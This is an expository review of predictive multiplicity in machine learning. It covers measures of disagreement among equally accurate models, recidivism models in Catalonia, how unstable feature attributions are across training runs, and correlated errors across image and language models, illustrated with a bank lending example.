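They applied this to eight datasets with a tolerance of one percentage point. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For predicting rearrest in the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The baseline misclassified 32.7% of the training records, so a model within the tolerance could have disagreed with it on up to 66% of them. The competing model with the highest discrepancy also disagreed with the baseline on 15.1% of test records, although their test error rates differed by only 1.1 percentage points.

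Marx and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of training a pool of models, in this case 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the weights. They found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. The pool therefore missed about three-quarters of the ambiguity, even though it was large and the models were all linear.

Ambiguity differed between racial groups. When models predicted violent crime, it was 72.9% among African Americans and 37.2% among white people. An overall figure can hide such a gap, so a bank would need to calculate ambiguity separately for each group of borrowers.

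### Measures for predicted probabilities

A predicted label doesn't show how confident a model is, so *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, measures the prediction range, from the lowest to the highest probability that models in the set assign to a sample. It also adapts ambiguity and discrepancy to probabilities by counting a conflict when the predicted risk changes by more than a chosen amount.

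Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon capacity measures the spread of the models' probabilities for a sample using entropy. The entropy of a prediction is its uncertainty in bits, which is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it considers two labels equally likely. The capacity is 2 to the power of C, where:

C = the maximum, over all ways of weighting the models, of (entropy of the weighted average prediction − weighted average of the models' entropies)

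The capacity is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities. It reaches its maximum, the number of possible labels, if each label gets a probability of 1 from some model. Suppose two models estimate an applicant's risk of default at 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. C is therefore 0.53, and the capacity is about 1.44.

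The table compares the measures for that applicant and two others. The last column is the ensemble margin, the distance between the models' average prediction and the 50% threshold.

| Predicted risk from two models | Pairwise disagreement | Prediction range | Rashomon capacity | Ensemble margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 1 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 55% and 95% | 0 | 0.40 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

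Pairwise disagreement is the same for the first two applicants, although the models' predictions barely differ for the first and strongly conflict for the second. It also doesn't capture the disagreement about the third applicant, which could matter if the bank used the predicted risk to set an interest rate. The range and the capacity reflect these differences but are very small for the first applicant, whom one model might reject and the other approve. The ensemble margin doesn't distinguish two uncertain predictions from two confident but opposite ones.

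Like ambiguity, the range and the capacity never fall when the bank adds models to a fixed set. Duplicates don't change them, but one extreme model can greatly increase either. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean prediction, depends less on any single model but more on how many copies of each prediction the pool contains.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* applied its measures to tasks in medicine, lending and criminal justice. The rearrest data had the highest discrepancy, but a dataset on apnea had the highest ambiguity, so tasks can rank differently on the two measures. In the rearrest task, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. In Marx and colleagues' results for violent crime, a different group had the most conflicting predictions. The measures also changed considerably depending on whether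 the researchers selected models by loss, AUC or calibration.

### Self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues (2024) introduced self-consistency, which Singh and Castillo describe as the probability that two models trained by the same procedure on different, equally sized samples of the data make the same prediction for a person. It measures how much a decision depends on which records are in the training data. The models don't have to pass a performance filter, so a low value can partly reflect models that are too inaccurate for a Rashomon set.

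Singh and Castillo apply self-consistency to any finite set of models, defining it as the probability that two different models picked at random from the set give the same label. This equals 1 minus pairwise disagreement. The bank's four applicants have self-consistencies of 1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The measure has the same weakness as pairwise disagreement, since it stays close to 1 if only a few models give a different label.

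*Be Intentional About Fairness!* derives the probability that a person's prediction flips within the largest possible Rashomon set, which contains every sufficiently accurate way of assigning labels to a dataset. The probability depends on how certain the person's outcome is and on properties of the dataset. Because this set is not limited to any model family, it includes patterns of labels that no ordinary training method would produce. Predictions may flip much less often among the models a bank trains.

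### Recidivism models in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo measured self-consistency for models that could replace RisCanvi, a risk-assessment system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 features, such as age at first offence and level of education. It predicts whether a released prisoner will return to prison for a new crime within five years.

The outcomes are hard to label because people sometimes return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into an algorithm, which reproduced the correct labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. They then used it to build a dataset of 17,542 releases up to 2019.

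The training data contain 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014 and 1,958 people released from 2015 to 2018 who had already reoffended. The others released from 2015 to 2018 are missing because, by 2019, five years would not have passed since their release. The test data contain 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison.

The search for models had three steps:

1. An integer-programming solver built scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each risk factor. No factor could have negative points, so a worse record could never lower someone's score. The researchers ran the solver with ten random seeds for four hours each.
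2. Starting from each of the ten results, a second search looked for models with a loss at most ε higher and the smallest possible gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. It ran for two hours at each of five tolerances from 0.01 to 0.05.
3. The researchers kept every model whose largest gap was within 5% of the best that the search had found, and combined the models from all ten seeds.

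At a tolerance of 0.01, this produced 78 models. The solver never proved that its starting models were the best possible, so the tolerance is relative to the best models it found.

Two models picked at random from the 78 gave the same prediction for a random person in the test data 91% of the time. The ten starting models were 64.6% accurate on average. If the 78 models had the same accuracy, the floor and the chance level would both be about 54%, and 91% agreement would correspond to an error consistency of about 0.80. Most of the models' mistakes therefore overlapped. Agreement also stayed well above the floor at every tolerance, for every demographic group, and in random subsets of 5 to 25 models.

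The models agreed this often even though their points for individual risk factors varied widely. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the decision threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements may have contributed to the agreement, because besides being accurate, each model had to satisfy the rule against negative points and have small gaps between groups.

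They describe the predictive multiplicity as limited, but the ambiguity is less reassuring. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, so at least one model dissented for about 30%. On average, two models disagreed about 9% of all people, which is about 30% of those contested people. Disagreement would be at that level if 14 of the 78 models dissented in each contested case.

The Catalan figure comes from a pool of 78 models, so the fairer comparison is with the 10% ambiguity that Marx and colleagues found using their own pool, although those models had no fairness requirements. Their 44% figure for COMPAS covers every linear classifier within the tolerance, so comparing it with the Catalan figure doesn't show that the Catalan models conflict less. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they did not test whether some other acceptable model could change a particular person's prediction.

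A further test gave each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, so that doubt would favour the person being assessed. Compared with the average starting model, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, rose only from 70.0% to 70.6%, so the policy mainly replaced false alarms with missed reoffenders. Plain accuracy rose to 71.2%, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been about as accurate.

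### Estimating disagreement from a few models

Calculating these measures for every new applicant would require the bank to run its whole set of models each time. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* proposes a score that needs only a small ensemble:

consistency = |average prediction − 0.5| − average change in each model's prediction when the input changes slightly

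The first term is the ensemble margin. The second, called local variability, lowers the score if small changes to the input have a large effect on the predictions. Suppose five models estimate an applicant's risk of default at 80% on average, which gives a margin of 0.30. If slight changes to the record typically move each estimate by five percentage points, the consistency is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If they move it by 25 points, the consistency is only 0.05.

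The study tested the score on language models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further for a specific task after their initial training on large amounts of text. The tasks were detecting paraphrases (MRPC), judging whether film reviews were positive (SST-2), and predicting customers' responses to bank marketing (Bank) and people's incomes (Adult). For each combination of model and task, the study kept 100 models with different random seeds whose error rates were within three percentage points of the lowest. It then checked how well the scores from small ensembles matched pairwise disagreement among all 100.

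The table gives the strength of the rank correlation, which is 1 if the score puts the samples in exactly the right order from most to least contested.

| Model and task | 1 model: margin only | 1 model: full score | 10 models: margin only | 10 models: full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MRPC | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.884 | 0.893 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.674 | 0.686 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 0.763 | 0.777 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
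| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.631 | 0.661 | 0.727 | 0.730 |
| T0, Bank | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.858 | 0.859 |
| T0, Adult | 0.728 | 0.734 | 0.869 | 0.865 |

Using ten models instead of one helps much more than adding local variability. With ten models, the full score is better than the margin by at most 0.009, and on Adult it is slightly worse. The largest improvement at any ensemble size was for BERT on MRPC with five models, where the correlation rose from 0.851 to 0.885. The small ensembles came from the same 100 models used as the benchmark, which probably makes the larger ensembles look a little better than they would against a separate set.

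The choice of what to measure matters more. An earlier score by Hamman and colleagues (2025) uses a model's confidence in one label instead of its distance from the threshold. A model that predicts repayment with high probability gives "will default" a low probability, so the score can wrongly rate the prediction as unstable. On the bank-marketing task, the score's correlation with pairwise disagreement was only about 0.06 to 0.07.

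The study also proves that a small ensemble's score is likely to be close to the full set's if the models' predictions are similar and don't change abruptly near the sample. The guarantee is too conservative for a bank to use when deciding how many models it needs. Suppose every model's prediction is within 0.05 of the average, and the bank wants to be 95% sure that the ensemble's score is no more than 0.01 too low. Even without the uncertainty from local variability, the formula would require about 740 models.

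In practice, far fewer models were enough to reproduce most decisions. The study used the score to choose which predictions a person should review. For BERT on MRPC, a single model matched the full set on both the prediction and whether to review it for 73% of sentence pairs. Ten models matched it for 89%, and 30 models for 91%.

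## Agreement among models that differ only in their training run

If the bank retrains a neural network on the same records, with the same architecture and settings but a new random seed, it gets a different network, usually with about the same accuracy. Any disagreement between the two comes from chance. The bank may want to know how often such networks disagree, and whether they rely on the same features when they make the same prediction.

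### Changing one random step at a time

The 80 pools that Apicella and colleagues trained show how much each random step contributes. Some pools varied only one step (the starting weights, the record order or dropout) and used fixed seeds for the other two, while others varied all three, as in ordinary training. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on the three tabular datasets, and ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that scans images for local patterns, on the two image datasets.

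The table gives the average accuracy of each pool and its standard deviation, with batches of 32 records.

| Dataset | What the network classifies | Features | Starting weights vary | Record order varies | Dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET | spoken names of letters | 617 | 86.2 ± 1.6% | 86.4 ± 1.2% | 86.3 ± 0.9% |
| Optical digits | handwritten digits | 64 | 95.4 ± 0.6% | 95.8 ± 0.3% | 95.8 ± 0.3% |
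| Waveform | three types of artificial signal | 21 | 84.5 ± 1.3% | 83.2 ± 1.2% | 83.2 ± 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 3,072 | 86.7 ± 0.3% | 86.6 ± 0.3% | 86.8 ± 0.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | greyscale pictures of clothes | 784 | 93.0 ± 0.2% | 92.9 ± 0.2% | 92.9 ± 0.2% |

On the tabular datasets, varying the starting weights tends to spread the accuracies most widely and produce the smallest Rashomon sets. When the accuracies are widely spread, the best network is far above average, so most of the others fall below the cutoff. If the ISOLET accuracies followed a bell curve, the best of 100 networks would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a tolerance of three percentage points, about 26 of the networks with different starting weights would pass, compared with about 80 of those with different dropout.

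The smaller sets nevertheless had more conflicting predictions. On the tabular datasets, ambiguity, counted here as conflict between any two networks in the set, was generally highest when the starting weights varied. Set size can't explain this, since larger sets tend to have higher ambiguity. Varying all three steps gave results close to those from varying the starting weights alone, so the starting weights probably cause most of the disagreement in ordinary training.

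The image datasets also show that set size does not predict disagreement. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but was mostly below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. On each dataset, the networks' accuracies are so close together that almost every network should pass at a tolerance of three points, so the two sets would be about the same size. Part of the difference probably comes from accuracy, since the CIFAR-10 networks make about twice as many errors and so can conflict on more images. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances, so a fairly small group of networks already produced most of the conflicts.

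Apicella and colleagues also calculated pairwise disagreement for each sample at the three-point tolerance. On several datasets, the networks agreed almost completely on most samples and conflicted mainly on a small subset. Conflicts affected a broader share of the images, but ambiguity on Fashion-MNIST was below 20%, so all the networks in the set agreed on more than 80% of its images. If the bank's networks behaved like the tabular ones, most applicants would get the same decision from any of them, but for a minority the decision would depend on the seed.

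One weakness of the experiment is that it used the same seed whenever it held a step fixed. In the pools that varied only record order or dropout, every network for a given dataset therefore began from the same starting weights, and different weights might have changed the results. This seems to have affected Waveform, where those pools averaged 83.2–83.9% accuracy across the four batch sizes, while pools with varied starting weights averaged 84.0–84.5%. The fixed weights may, by chance, have been slightly worse than average.

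### Comparing attributions when the predictions match

To find out whether networks give the same answer for different reasons, Apicella and colleagues compared the features that each pair's attributions ranked highest, using only samples for which both networks predicted the same class:

top-k overlap = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Suppose models A and B both predict that applicant 1 will default. A's three most important features are unpaid balances, recent inquiries and income, and B's are recent inquiries, unpaid balances and length of credit history. They share two of the three, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3. The measure ignores order within the lists, so the difference between A's and B's top features doesn't lower the overlap. Two random lists of k features would share k/d of their features on average, where d is the total number of features. With 12 features, the chance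 level for a top-3 list is 25%.

The networks' attributions came from four methods:

- **Vanilla gradients** measure how much the score for the predicted class changes when a feature changes very slightly.
- **Integrated gradients** add up these changes along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the actual sample.
- **Occlusion** hides part of the input and measures how much the score changes.
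- **Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts from the final score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the features.

Apicella and colleagues calculated the overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. For Waveform, which has 21 features, these lists contain between one and about five features. The pattern was broadly the same for all four methods and all four list lengths. The table summarises the usual results on the tabular datasets.

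| What varied | Rashomon set | Conflicting predictions | Top-k overlap when predictions match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | smallest | most | lower |
| Record order | usually largest | fewer | higher |
| Dropout | large | fewer | higher |
| All three | close to starting weights | close to starting weights | lower |

Networks with different starting weights differ more even when they give the same answer. The comparison leaves out samples that a pair of networks labels differently, so those disagreements can't explain the lower overlap.

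On the image datasets, the random steps made less difference to overlap, and a looser tolerance barely changed it. Apicella and colleagues suggest that ResNet-20 may learn similar basic visual features from any starting point, but acknowledge that they can't separate the architecture's effect from the data's because they never trained both architectures on the same dataset. Two random top-10% lists share about 10% of their features on average, whether the lists have six entries or 307. This weakens the paper's argument that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10% includes about 307 values instead of a handful.

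### Networks with nearly identical outputs

In 2023, Müller and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their starting weights. They trained every network on the same records in the same order, and kept those whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best.

| | AG News | Dry Bean | Breast Cancer | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | news texts | measurements of beans | measurements of tumours | radar signals |
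| Networks trained | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Networks kept | 20 | 99 | 100 | 51 |
| Average accuracy | 91% | 89% | 95% | 86% |
| Average distance between outputs | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Top features compared | 11 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 30 | 8 of 34 |

The distance between outputs compares the probabilities that two networks assign to the classes. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all, so these networks had nearly identical outputs. Spieker and colleagues slightly overstated the similarity by describing the outputs as exactly the same.

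For two networks f and g, the difference between their explanations is:

D(f, g) = (1 / |X|) × the sum of d(φ(f, x), φ(g, x)) over all samples x in X

- X contains the held-out samples for which f and g predict the same label, and |X| is the number of these samples.
- φ(f, x) is the list of attributions that a given method produces for network f and sample x.
- d is a measure of the distance between two such lists.

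Müller and colleagues used five attribution methods and four distance measures. One measure is based on the top-k features that two lists share. A stricter version also requires each shared feature to have the same sign in both lists, which means it pushes both predictions in the same direction. The other two measures are versions of Euclidean distance, which compares the sizes of the attributions.

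The measures based on top features showed large and widely varying differences in nearly all cases. Euclidean distances were often small for gradient methods on the simpler tabular datasets. The two kinds of measure can disagree because a tiny change can reorder features of similar importance. If one network assigns an importance of 0.21 to unpaid balances and 0.20 to recent inquiries, and another assigns 0.20 and 0.21, the Euclidean distance is only about 0.014, but the top feature is different. A bank that gives rejected applicants a ranked list of reasons would list these two in a different order depending on which network it used.

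Müller and colleagues conclude that an explanation computed for one network shouldn't be reused for another, no matter how similarly the two perform. If the bank stored applicants' explanations and then retrained its network, it would have to compute the explanations again. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025) notes that word-by-word explanations of large language models are also sensitive to randomness in training.

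### Identifying a network from its explanations

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested whether two networks' attributions are recognisably different. They took the attributions that both networks gave for the same images and trained a simple classifier to identify which network had produced each one. If M is the accuracy of that classifier, then:

consistency = 1 − the average of 2 × |M − 0.5| over all pairs of networks

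Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right.

Watson and colleagues trained a 121-layer network several times to detect edema (fluid build-up) in chest X-rays, with an average accuracy of 76%. Consistency was 33% with SHAP, so the classifier correctly identified which network an explanation came from about 83% of the time. With integrated gradients, consistency was 17%. Networks that read handwritten digits had a consistency of 0% to 22%, although they were at least 95% accurate.

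Support vector machines trained on the same digits had a consistency of 94%. Their training has essentially one best solution, so a new seed or record order barely changes the model. If SHAP alone made the attributions distinguishable, it should have done so for these models too.

Low consistency doesn't show that two networks rely on very different features. If one network's score for a single pixel were always slightly higher than the other's, the classifier could tell the two networks apart every time, even if all the other scores matched. Watson and colleagues also made only a few comparisons for each architecture, and they didn't restrict those comparisons to images on which the networks agreed.

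Digit-reading networks trained with different seeds had very similar final layers but substantially different middle layers, which suggests that they reached similar outputs through different intermediate features.

### Clusters of explanations

An average distance can't show whether explanations vary around one typical pattern or fall into distinct types. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, looks for such types in four steps:

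1. Train the same kind of model many times on the same records.
2. Choose test samples for which a reference model's predicted probability is close to 50%.
3. Average each trained model's SHAP values over these samples, so that every run has one list of attributions.
4. Scale the lists so that only the relative sizes of the attributions matter, and cluster them with k-means. Accept more than one cluster only if the silhouette score is high enough.

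On the Adult Income data, neural networks formed two clusters in each of five random training-test splits, with 200 runs per split. Accuracy was about 85% and varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points between runs. The reported spread of runs implies that the smaller cluster contained about 34% to 41% of them. The clusters differed most clearly in capital gains, which had a strongly negative average attribution in one and a weakly negative one in the other. On a breast cancer dataset, all the networks formed a single cluster.

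The clustering doesn't require models to give the same predictions, although the paper's subtitle refers to models that "agree on predictions". Bensmail separately compares the predicted probabilities of one representative model from each cluster, but doesn't use this comparison to remove conflicting samples from the attributions. Those attributions are averages over borderline samples, where accurate models are most likely to conflict, so some of the difference between the clusters could come from networks that gave different answers. The clusters may also be fairly close together. The lowest cosine similarities reported for the five divisions were between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means that two lists have the same proportions.

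Changing the seed had no effect on logistic regression, so Bensmail varied the penalty on large weights instead. The breast cancer models again formed two clusters, and the strength of the penalty determined which cluster a model was in. An earlier version of the study reported that both clusters covered the same range of penalties. The revised result is more plausible, because logistic regression has a single best solution for each penalty, and similar penalties should give similar models.

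### The effect of more training data

Explanations may vary partly because there is too little data to determine which features matter. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tested this by training models on progressively larger parts of five datasets. For each dataset, they selected the three best configurations from 17 kinds of model, and none of those selected was a neural network. The SHAP explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training samples and became more alike as the amount of data grew.

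In a comparison that is close to retraining a single model, Poiret and colleagues trained each configuration ten times on overlapping parts of the data and measured how similar its explanations were. The correlation between training size and similarity was 0.89 for COMPAS, 0.46 for a diabetes dataset and 0.41 for Framingham, a study of heart disease. They call all three correlations significant, but after their correction for multiple tests, only the one for COMPAS has a p-value below the usual 5% threshold.

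The other comparison measured how close the different models came to a consensus, defined as their average explanation at the largest training size. The correlation between this closeness and training size was slightly weaker than in the first comparison for COMPAS (0.77) but much stronger for diabetes (0.86) and Framingham (0.88). Some of this convergence follows from the definition, because the consensus is an average over the models trained on the most data.

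The pattern did not hold on two datasets. Models trained on a student dataset already agreed closely with little data. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the models predicted barely better than chance, so they don't show how accurate models behave. On some datasets, explanations were also similar at very small sample sizes, when the models predicted poorly. Poiret and colleagues therefore warn that agreement between explanations doesn't show that a model has learned the task.

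### Do different attributions mean different reasons?

Two lists of attributions can differ because the models differ or because the attribution method is unreliable. SHAP, for example, estimates what a network would predict without a given feature. It fills in the missing value from other records, called the background, and repeats this for many combinations of features. Using every record and combination would usually take too long, so SHAP takes a sample. Two runs on the same network can therefore give different attributions.

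*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two runs of SHAP explain the same network's rejection of a loan application differently. In one run, the three most important features are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the other, they are savings, checking account status and credit history. A bank that had retrained its network between the two runs might wrongly attribute the difference to the retraining.

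To separate the effect of retraining from that of SHAP's choice of background records, Hwang and colleagues retrained models with SHAP's settings fixed, then reran SHAP on one fixed model with new samples of 100 background records. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on datasets of 392 and 988 records, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 records. The result on the small datasets fits what Poiret and colleagues found, since retrained models should differ more when data are scarce.

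The size of the problem depends on the dataset. For one type of neural network on German Credit, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of SHAP runs. On a larger set of credit records, the most common top feature ranked first in only 70% of runs, and two runs on the same network had different top features in 43% of comparisons. Hwang and colleagues can't attribute all of this variation to the background sample, because they didn't fully control SHAP's choice of feature combinations.

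Müller and colleagues reduced this noise by repeating the explanations ten times and raising the number of samples until a further increase no longer halved the differences. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples as others, and the default settings of a common software package were too low for many networks. Some noise remained, and for the news texts, two runs of KernelSHAP (a standard version of SHAP) on the same network differed by an average distance of 0.95 at the setting used for the main comparison.

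The four methods that Apicella and colleagues used avoid this problem because they give the same result every time for a given network and fixed settings. But such methods can still disagree. Müller and colleagues ranked pairs of methods by how much they disagreed on the same network and found no ranking that held across all datasets and measures. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) also finds that different methods show different biases when applied to the same model with the same seed, so at least some of the bias comes from the methods. The comparison by Apicella and colleagues is more robust because its main pattern appeared with all four methods.

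Attributions may also partly reflect a network's starting weights. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select the most important features in a tiny dataset on corals. The selected features overlapped more between networks with the same starting weights but different training data than between networks with the same data but different seeds. Every network in the pools for record order and dropout shared its starting weights, so the higher overlap in those pools could partly come from those weights. It could also reflect a real similarity, because their predictions agreed more too.

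Attributions are sometimes fairly stable across training runs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) ranked genes by importance and measured how much each gene's percentile varied between training seeds. For ordinary integrated gradients, the typical standard deviation was 9 to 11 percentile points in one analysis, compared with 28 for random rankings. The overall order was fairly reproducible, but shifts of that size could change which genes made a short list.

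The table shows which checks each study made. The fourth column matters because a difference in attributions can show different reasons for the same answer only if the answers match.

| Study | What varied | Performance requirement | Only matching predictions? | Checks on the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apicella and colleagues | starting weights, record order and dropout, separately and together | within 0.1 to 3 points of the best | yes | four methods |
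| Müller and colleagues | starting weights | within 5 points of the best | yes | five methods; repeated runs on each network |
| Watson and colleagues | seed, record order and dropout rate | none, but accuracies were similar | no | two methods; three quality measures; comparison with support vector machines |
| Poiret and colleagues | training data and type of model | best three configurations | no | one method; two similarity measures |
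| Bensmail | seed, or penalty for logistic regression | none, but accuracies were similar | no | one method; same background for every run |
| Hwang and colleagues | training seed and SHAP's sample, separately | none after tuning | no | repeated runs on a fixed model; comparison with random rankings |

Watson and colleagues used quality measures that test, for example, whether attributions correctly predict how a network's output changes when its input changes. These measures were only weakly correlated with consistency, so the researchers infer that the networks caused the inconsistency. The weak correlation alone doesn't establish this, because an attribution method can pass such tests and still respond to trivial differences between networks.

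Even an accurate attribution can make two models look more different than they are in practice. Suppose the bank's records include both an applicant's monthly salary and annual income, and one network uses only the salary while another uses only the income. Their attributions would have different leading features, but their predictions would match for every applicant whose two figures were consistent, because both networks rely on what the applicant earns.

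A more direct test is to change the inputs and see whether the predictions still match. The bank could raise the salary without changing the income, and only the first network's prediction would change. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, similarly compared near-optimal networks that differed only in their seeds. In an example from genetics, the networks could agree on the kinds of input found in the data but gave noticeably different predictions for a hypothetical pair of parents. Their sensitivity to individual inputs also varied, with standard deviations above 0.1 when most of the true sensitivities were around 0.1. When the networks also received a label for the type of genetic cross, their predictions for that pair became much more similar.

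## Agreement among models with different architectures

Unlike networks that differ only in their seed, a linear model and a decision tree can't represent exactly the same functions, so replacing one with the other could change the bank's predictions and attributions more than retraining does. In practice, models with different architectures share many of their mistakes. How much their attributions differ depends on the kinds of model compared.

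### Shared mistakes in image classifiers

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared 16 standard image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measured their error consistency, which is 0 when two models are right or wrong on the same images only as often as expected by chance. On 160 line drawings, the highest value was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families and have 121 and 18 layers. For two models with 50% accuracy, that value would mean being both right or both wrong on about 90% of images, compared with 50% by chance. Consistency was higher on average between networks from the same family, but it was also high across families.

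A further test used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections inspired by the primate brain, had an error consistency of 0.711 with ResNet-50, which has no such connections. The average was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person.

All these networks learned from the same photographs, which looked very different from the test images. The networks may therefore have shared weaknesses that came from the data rather than from similar designs.

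Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, also varied the training data. They compared 82 ImageNet classifiers with a ResNet-50 and measured the share of images that only one model in each pair classified correctly. This share was lowest for networks that differed only in their starting weights. It was higher when the hyperparameters differed, and rose further with differences in architecture, training objective and training data, in that order. Most comparisons used models with accuracies between 74% and 78%. If the models' errors were independent, the share would be about 34% to 38% across that range, so differences in accuracy can't explain much of the increase.

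ALIGN, which learned by matching images to captions, was the model that differed most from ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN 75.5%, but combining their predictions gave 83.4%. A gain that large is possible only if each model is often right where the other is wrong. CLIP, another model trained on captions, did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Changing the architecture alone didn't produce such specialities.

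The categories overlap because models trained on different data often had a different objective too, so Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues can't fully separate the two effects. Still, their results suggest that a bank that wants models with independent mistakes would gain more from a new source of data than from a new architecture.

### The same wrong answers in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

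| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The chance level assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than this.

On HuggingFace, two models chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. Accuracy also mattered, and on HELM it mattered more than company. In the HELM regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy, while sharing a company adds 2.2 points. Models that pass a performance filter may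 therefore share more mistakes than the pool as a whole.

Models from different companies can also behave alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its language models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread roughly evenly from 23% to 100%, so on about half of the questions more than 60% of the models made the same choice. Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, which would mark models wrong for choosing the correct option.

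Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews. With independent rankings, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but using different models didn't give applicants 20 independent chances.

The newest results suggest that even a real drop in error correlation can have little effect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 language models from five families that judged whether claims were true. They measured how often two models both accept a false claim:

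shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With ρ = 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering the share of false claims each model accepts to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

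Those correlations are averages within and between families, which Gorbett and colleagues measured by using a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Shared error was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of probe, correlation was lower between families (0.35) than within them (0.42), but shared error was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Shared error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

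None of these studies of language models applied a Rashomon tolerance, so their averages include pairs with quite different accuracies.

### Four models with equal performance

Models can make similar mistakes even when they have learned different relationships. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, built an example they call the Rashomon Quartet. They generated 1,000 observations with three features and this formula:

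y = sin((3x₁ + x₂) / 5) + noise

The third feature, x₃, doesn't appear in the formula, but every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9. A linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network each explained 72.9% of the variation in y on separate test data, with a root mean squared error of 0.354.

Biecek and colleagues compared the models with partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction as one feature changes while the others keep their usual spread of values.

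| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | strongest effect | less than a third of x₁'s coefficient | small negative effect |
| Decision tree | only feature used | not used | not used |
| Random forest | about twice as strong as the others | positive effect | positive effect |
| Neural network | as important as x₂ | as important as x₁ | effect changes direction |

The tree can omit x₂ because x₁ carries much of the same information. The forest uses x₃ because each of its trees is built using a random selection of features, and x₃ is often used in place of the others.

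The models nevertheless tended to overestimate and underestimate the same observations. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.333, so even the true formula would have a typical error of that size. This noise accounts for almost 90% of each model's squared error, and no architecture could remove it.

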